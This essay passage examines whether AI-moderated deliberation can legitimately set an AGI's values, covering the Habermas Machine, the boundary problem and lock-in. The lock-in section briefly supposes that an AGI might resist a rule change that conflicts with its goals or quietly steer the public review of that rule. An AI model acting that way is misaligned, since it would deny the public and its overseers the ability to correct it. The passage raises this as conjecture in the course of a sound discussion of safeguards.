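- Inclusion: the people a decision affects can help to make it, or help to choose who does.
- Authorisation: those people, or institutions that answer to them, gave the decision-makers their power and can take it back.
- Public reasons: the decision-makers explain the decision in terms that opponents can examine.
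- Accountability: an identifiable person or body answers for the decision and can lose power because of it.
- Contestability: people can challenge and change both the decision and the procedure that produced it.

How well an AGI moderator meets these conditions could vary widely depending on who runs it. A company might pick the participants, run the discussion on its own system and promise to follow the result. A parliament might instead create an assembly with an AGI moderator by law, put an independent body in charge and vote on the assembly's recommendations.

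| Condition | Company | Public mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Can invite people from any country, but decides whom to invite | Citizens can take part or elect representatives, but foreigners usually can't |
| Authorisation | Comes from the company's owners | Comes from an elected parliament, which can end the mandate |
| Public reasons | The company may publish its reasons | Members debate and vote in public |
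| Accountability | To shareholders, courts and customers | To voters and courts |
| Contestability | Users can send feedback, which the company may ignore | Voters can press for a new law or elect a new parliament |

The company does better on one of the five conditions, since it can include people from every country where it has users. It may meet the other four, but outsiders have little power to make it do so.

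Customers of a recipe app can reasonably be said to authorise the company's rule by continuing to use the product. That argument is much less convincing if the AGI runs the only pharmacy in town, and it doesn't apply to people who are affected without being customers, such as the heart patient's sister.

A better defence is that developers have to give a system some values before any parliament acts, and that asking the public is better than asking nobody. *Power to the People?* (2022) accepts that public participation is a useful tool for responsible development. But it argues that participation organised by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", where participants hold rights and decision-makers answer to them. It also warns of co-optation, which could happen if a company consults people mainly to win their support. On this view, the 10,000 can advise the company about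 the one-day delay, but the company should not claim that they settled the matter for everyone.

A public mandate can also fail if parliament ignores the assembly, or if ministers use the AGI's group statement to justify something they had already planned. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) lists this kind of justification among the dangerous uses of such tools.

### Can a summary speak for the people?

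Even an honest government might come to treat an AGI's summary as the will of the people. Revel and Pénigaud cite Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. If an AGI could tell what people want more accurately than an election can, it isn't obvious why anyone should still vote.

Revel and Pénigaud reply that there is no exact collective will for the machine to find. One of their reasons comes from social choice theory. Suppose seven people rank the three rules for the heart patient:

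| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Never | Delay | Always |
| Two | Delay | Always | Never |
| One | Always | Delay | Never |

"Never" wins if the group counts only first choices. "Delay" wins by nine points to eight under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Both methods are defensible, and the rankings don't show which result is the group's real will.

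People's preferences also depend on how someone asks for them. The same group may vote differently by secret ballot than by a show of hands. Secrecy protects people from pressure, while an open vote makes them answerable to one another, so neither method obviously reveals what they truly want.

Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare a good summary to a compass, which helps people choose a direction but doesn't prescribe a route. They warn against claiming more, because a government that says it knows exactly what the people want can dismiss its opponents as mistaken about their own will.

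They have three further objections to making an AI's summary binding, and these would still apply if the summary were very accurate:

- Voters should be able to see how the rules work, and to see that everyone else can see it too. A person who votes for "never" knows that her vote counts once. If she writes 65 words to a language model, she can't tell how much they affected the statement.
- A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, but it cannot take responsibility for the answer as an official can.
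- People authorise a representative on the condition that they can withdraw their support. If they believed that the moderator was far more intelligent than they are, nobody would feel qualified to disagree, and the authorisation would in practice become unconditional.

Sætra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, argue that algorithms designed to find policies with majority support leave out political leadership. Competitive elections give leaders an interest in governing well, but that incentive doesn't apply to an algorithm that picks the most popular policy.

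The first objection is weaker than it looks, because few voters could explain the Schulze method or check a national count themselves. But independent observers can recount ballots and get the same total, while they have no comparable way to check an AI's summary.

A parliament could answer most of the remaining objections by treating the AGI's statement like a draft from the civil service. Members would read it, amend it if they wished, and vote on it, and voters could then hold them responsible. Revel and Pénigaud's own position is compatible with this. They follow Habermas's two-track model of democracy. AI summaries belong to the first track, in which people in cafés, associations and newspapers discuss problems without having to decide anything. In the second track, parliaments, courts and agencies turn the results into binding decisions and justify them.

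Some political philosophers would let language models help people find information and hold leaders to account, but would keep them out of the formal procedures by which a democracy makes decisions. They argue that some parts of democracy, such as citizens hearing one another out, are valuable in themselves, so automating them would destroy what makes them worthwhile. They also argue that people with unequal power and deep disagreements need a procedure that they can all see is fair. AI companies funded many of the experiments with AI and deliberation, which has led some critics to suspect "democracy-washing". The philosophers' objections would apply even if the companies' motives were good.

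The distinction between advisory and binding statements may be hard to maintain in practice. If parliament adopted 50 of the AGI's statements in a row without changing a word, the statements would in effect be binding. An observer could check for this by recording how often members amend or reject them.

Keeping AI on the first track also limits what the original proposal can achieve, because if the consensus is only advisory, someone else still has to decide what the AGI does about the pills.

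Revel and Pénigaud would accept that limit. They propose an AI Reflector, which questions each person privately about an open-ended problem, offers opposing facts and stories, and then summarises where people agree and disagree. They compare it with citizens' assemblies, which typically only about 8% to 13% of invited people agree to join. An assembly's members form a group that can claim the proposals as its own and defend them, an advantage no summary can match. But assemblies usually work on questions their sponsors wrote, whereas a community could use a Reflector to raise a question nobody in power had asked. The community's independence would depend on who supplied the model. Revel and Pénigaud also concede that people could not understand how a Reflector reached its summary, which is another reason not to let it decide anything.

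### The idea of democracy inside the Habermas Machine

Revel and Pénigaud ask what people should do with an AI's output, while Palomo Hernández examines the kind of democracy that a tool's design assumes. The Habermas Machine's designers value efficiency, fairness and scale. Palomo Hernández concludes that the machine makes participants "political patients" rather than agents, because they provide it with input more than it helps them argue with one another. The design also leaves out parties, unions and other associations, which normally connect a small group's discussion with the wider public.

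He argues that the machine gets its legitimacy only from its output, an agreed statement, and that this misreads Habermas. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Habermas expects people who argue sincerely to be open to agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their views. But the discussion doesn't fail if they never agree. A democratic decision is only presumed to be reasonable.

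Palomo Hernández takes two requirements from this account. Reflexivity means people may challenge anything, including the rules of the discussion. Fallibility means every result stays open to later challenge. He thinks the machine meets neither requirement, because participants can't dispute its procedure and it treats the final statement as conclusive.

The criticism of the experiments is largely fair, but it applies less to the machine itself. A group statement can report a disagreement, and Palomo Hernández admits that a group could use the machine on questions its members had chosen. Nothing in the software would stop the group from revisiting its statement a year later. Reflexivity and fallibility are therefore better treated as requirements for the institution that uses the machine. A parliament could meet them by letting the assembly change its own rules and by setting a date to review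 the result.

His article sets aside claims about AGI and covers only existing, specialised tools. The two requirements would matter more if an AGI enforced the result, because it could apply a mistaken rule to thousands of heart patients on the day it received it, whereas a mistaken statement from an experiment affects nobody.

### Should the public decide at all?

These critics want the public to have more control than an AI mediator gives it. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to the broader demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. The heart patient's case helps to test these objections.

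| Himmelreich's objection | A reply for the case of an AGI |
|---|---|
| The demand rests on weak grounds, because these decisions don't need the kind of legitimation that participation would supply | This may be true of an app's layout, but a system that can overrule a competent adult has power over him that needs justifying |
| Participation duplicates existing governance | Many countries have laws on when a doctor may override a patient, but those laws may not cover an AGI or the company that runs it |
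| It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice | AI moderation could make it cheaper, though people would still have to give up their time |
| It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks problems and creates new ones | Experts overlook problems too, and briefings could help the public notice more |
| It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it | Participation alone won't correct unequal wealth or power, but it may help people expose the injustice |

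The second objection is the strongest here, because a health ministry already has lawyers, doctors and complaints procedures, and a new assembly could easily ignore that expertise. But the objection is weaker when an AGI operates across borders, because no single ministry is in charge.

Himmelreich still wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and says the question is more how to democratise AI than whether to. His position is compatible with the public mandate described above. A regulator could use an AI-moderated assembly for advice and still take responsibility for the rule.

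Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend a wider role for the public. They identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible-sounding misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks, and argue only against dismissing it too early.

Supporters of participation can also object to the search for one set of principles. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed the ten projects OpenAI funded in 2023 and interviewed some of the teams. They found several rarely stated assumptions behind the program, including that participation had to work on a large scale, concern a single model, and produce consensus on abstract principles. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps without technology companies in charge. The patients and nurses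 of one hospital might decide together how its prescription system should treat a sudden cancellation. They would know far more about the problem than 10,000 strangers, and everyone the rule affected would be close by, but one hospital can't set the limits of a system that people use everywhere.

People can also take part in a decision without having power over it. A hospital patient who attends every meeting, for example, has no control if the manager can ignore the outcome. Some theorists therefore want employees and the public to have a vote inside the companies that develop AI, while others would leave control to existing governments.

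### Experts, philosophers and moral facts

Academic writers on AGI have disagreed about how much the public should decide. Of 81 books and articles on the ethics of AGI collected in 2019, 38 came from technical fields such as computer science, and these writers leaned toward control by technical experts. They feared that the public had no examples from which to judge an unfamiliar technology, and that politicians would respond to short-term pressures. Some wanted to combine democratic governance with limited "benevolent stewardship" from above.

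The philosophical authors tended to favor democratic governance. They pointed out that new technologies rarely benefit everyone equally, and that a well-controlled AGI could serve a small group. Some also doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine nobody had built. The two groups may have differed partly because they expected different outcomes from AGI. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 21% of theorists thought AGI was likely to turn out extremely badly, compared with 7% of technical researchers.

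They also disagreed about whether an AGI could discover moral facts, meaning moral claims that are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Technical authors were more hopeful, partly because many societies have arrived at similar rules, such as bans on murder. Philosophical authors warned that if there are no moral facts, an AGI that assumed they existed might search forever, or might adopt an arbitrary principle as a fact and enforce it on everyone. If it announced that life always outweighs choice, people could not easily tell whether it had discovered a fact or made a mistake.

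These tendencies come from a fairly small and now dated literature, and rest on one researcher's reading of it. Works were also divided by which of two databases listed them, not by the author's training, so the same writer could appear on both sides. Still, the disagreement matters for AI moderation, because people who could look up moral facts would have less reason to deliberate.

The philosopher Sean Donahue gives people a reason to deliberate even if an AGI could find the right answer without them. His paper *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* is about rule by those who know best. According to Stone's summary, Donahue thinks the common objections to epistocracy may not apply to AI, but he objects that AI rule would deny a people the chance to achieve something moral together. Suppose an AGI had told Ireland the best possible abortion law and everyone had obeyed. The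 Irish would have had a good law, but they would not have worked it out for themselves.

Defenders of AI rule could reply that a good law matters more to the women it affects than the nation's sense of achievement does. An AGI moderator partly avoids having to choose between the two, because people still have to consider the question and accept the answer. But they achieve less themselves if the moderator finds the compromise and writes the statement.

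### Who are the people?

All of this assumes that we know who should decide, a question philosophers call the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because someone must first decide who may vote.

The result can depend on who is counted. Suppose a country of ten million people develops an AGI, and 70% of them want it to override patients in serious danger. The system also has 90 million users abroad, of whom 30% want the same. The rule has a clear majority in the country, but only 34% support among all 100 million people.

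One common principle is to include everyone a decision affects. Another is to include only those who are subject to it, meaning people it can be enforced against. The heart patient counts under both principles, while his sister counts only under the first. For a hospital's system, the difference might be a few thousand relatives. For an AGI that could change jobs, wars and the climate, the first principle would include nearly everyone on Earth.

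A random sample could represent the world's population, but many countries would hardly appear in it. In a sample of 1,000, each member would represent about eight million people, so Ireland could expect less than one seat. Organisers could guarantee every country a seat, but each person in a small country would then have far more influence than each person in India or China.

A global assembly would also need someone to authorise it, and there is no world parliament to do so. Governments could act together through the United Nations, but many of them don't hold free elections, so their approval would be weak evidence of what their people wanted.

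Even so, the Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make "community assemblies and global citizen deliberation" central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track reported on events in Geneva and the launch of its white paper. Later that month it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, with practical steps to support a citizens' track there. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

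In the autumn of 2026, the Citizens' Track was still seeking support within the UN process and developing its methods. Its stated goals concern how people can inform and shape AI governance. Even if it achieved them, governments and companies would keep the formal power to decide what an AGI may do.

People who are not yet born are harder to include because they can't attend an assembly, and predictions of what they will value may reflect the predictors' values more than theirs. An assembly could appoint some members to argue for future generations, but a future heart patient might object that these members had guessed wrong about him. He would have less reason to object if he inherited a real power to change the rule.

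### Keeping the decision open

Lock-in means a decision has become so hard to reverse that people have to live with it even when they would now choose differently. It is a particular danger when developers build a consensus into a powerful AI system.

People are likely to change their minds. Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983 and removed it in 2018. Participants in America in One Room moved most of the way back toward their earlier views on immigration within ten months. Groups can also agree on a rule that later generations regard as a serious injustice, as Gabriel fears we may be doing now. A democracy can survive such mistakes because it can change its laws.

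An AGI could make change more difficult in several ways:

- The system might resist a new rule that conflicted with its existing goals, just as those goals might bias it as a moderator, though this too is conjecture.
- The system might influence the review. If people relied on it for information about medicine, it could lead them to keep the rule without ever forbidding them to change it.
- Institutions would adapt. Hospitals, insurers and courts might build their procedures around the one-day delay, so that changing it became expensive.
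- Defenders of the rule could appeal to the original consensus, and tell anyone who objected that the people had already spoken.

A simple safeguard is to approve the delay for a fixed term, perhaps five years, after which it would lapse unless a new assembly renewed it. But the AGI must still handle the heart patient's order if the rule lapses, so the group also has to agree on a default. Anyone who prefers that default then has a reason to obstruct the new assembly.

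Another safeguard is to let someone other than the developer and the AGI start a review, such as a court, a regulator, or a fixed number of citizens who sign a petition. Reviewers would also need evidence not selected by the AGI. A record of minority positions from the first deliberation would help by showing which objections the original group had heard and rejected. Developers would also have to keep the technical ability to retrain the system or shut it down. Otherwise, a new vote could change the written rule without changing how the AGI behaves.

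Legitimacy depends on who can change the values, as well as how easy they are to change. Anthropic can freely amend its constitution, which avoids lock-in but doesn't protect principles that the public supports. One option for values chosen under a public mandate is to let the developer propose changes but require the public to approve them.

Some rules should also be harder to change than others. If people remove the one-day delay and regret it, they can restore it for later patients. But if they lift a ban on helping to design dangerous viruses, a single mistake could kill many people before anyone votes again. A group might therefore let a simple majority change the delay, but require much wider agreement and a long wait to lift the ban.

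Palomo Hernández's two requirements, reflexivity and fallibility, seem to conflict. If people may challenge everything, including the procedure, a majority could vote to make the one-day delay permanent and bar anyone from reopening the question. Reflexivity seems to allow the vote, but fallibility forbids its result. A group that wants to keep both requirements has to protect, even from its own majority, the rule that later groups may reopen all the others.
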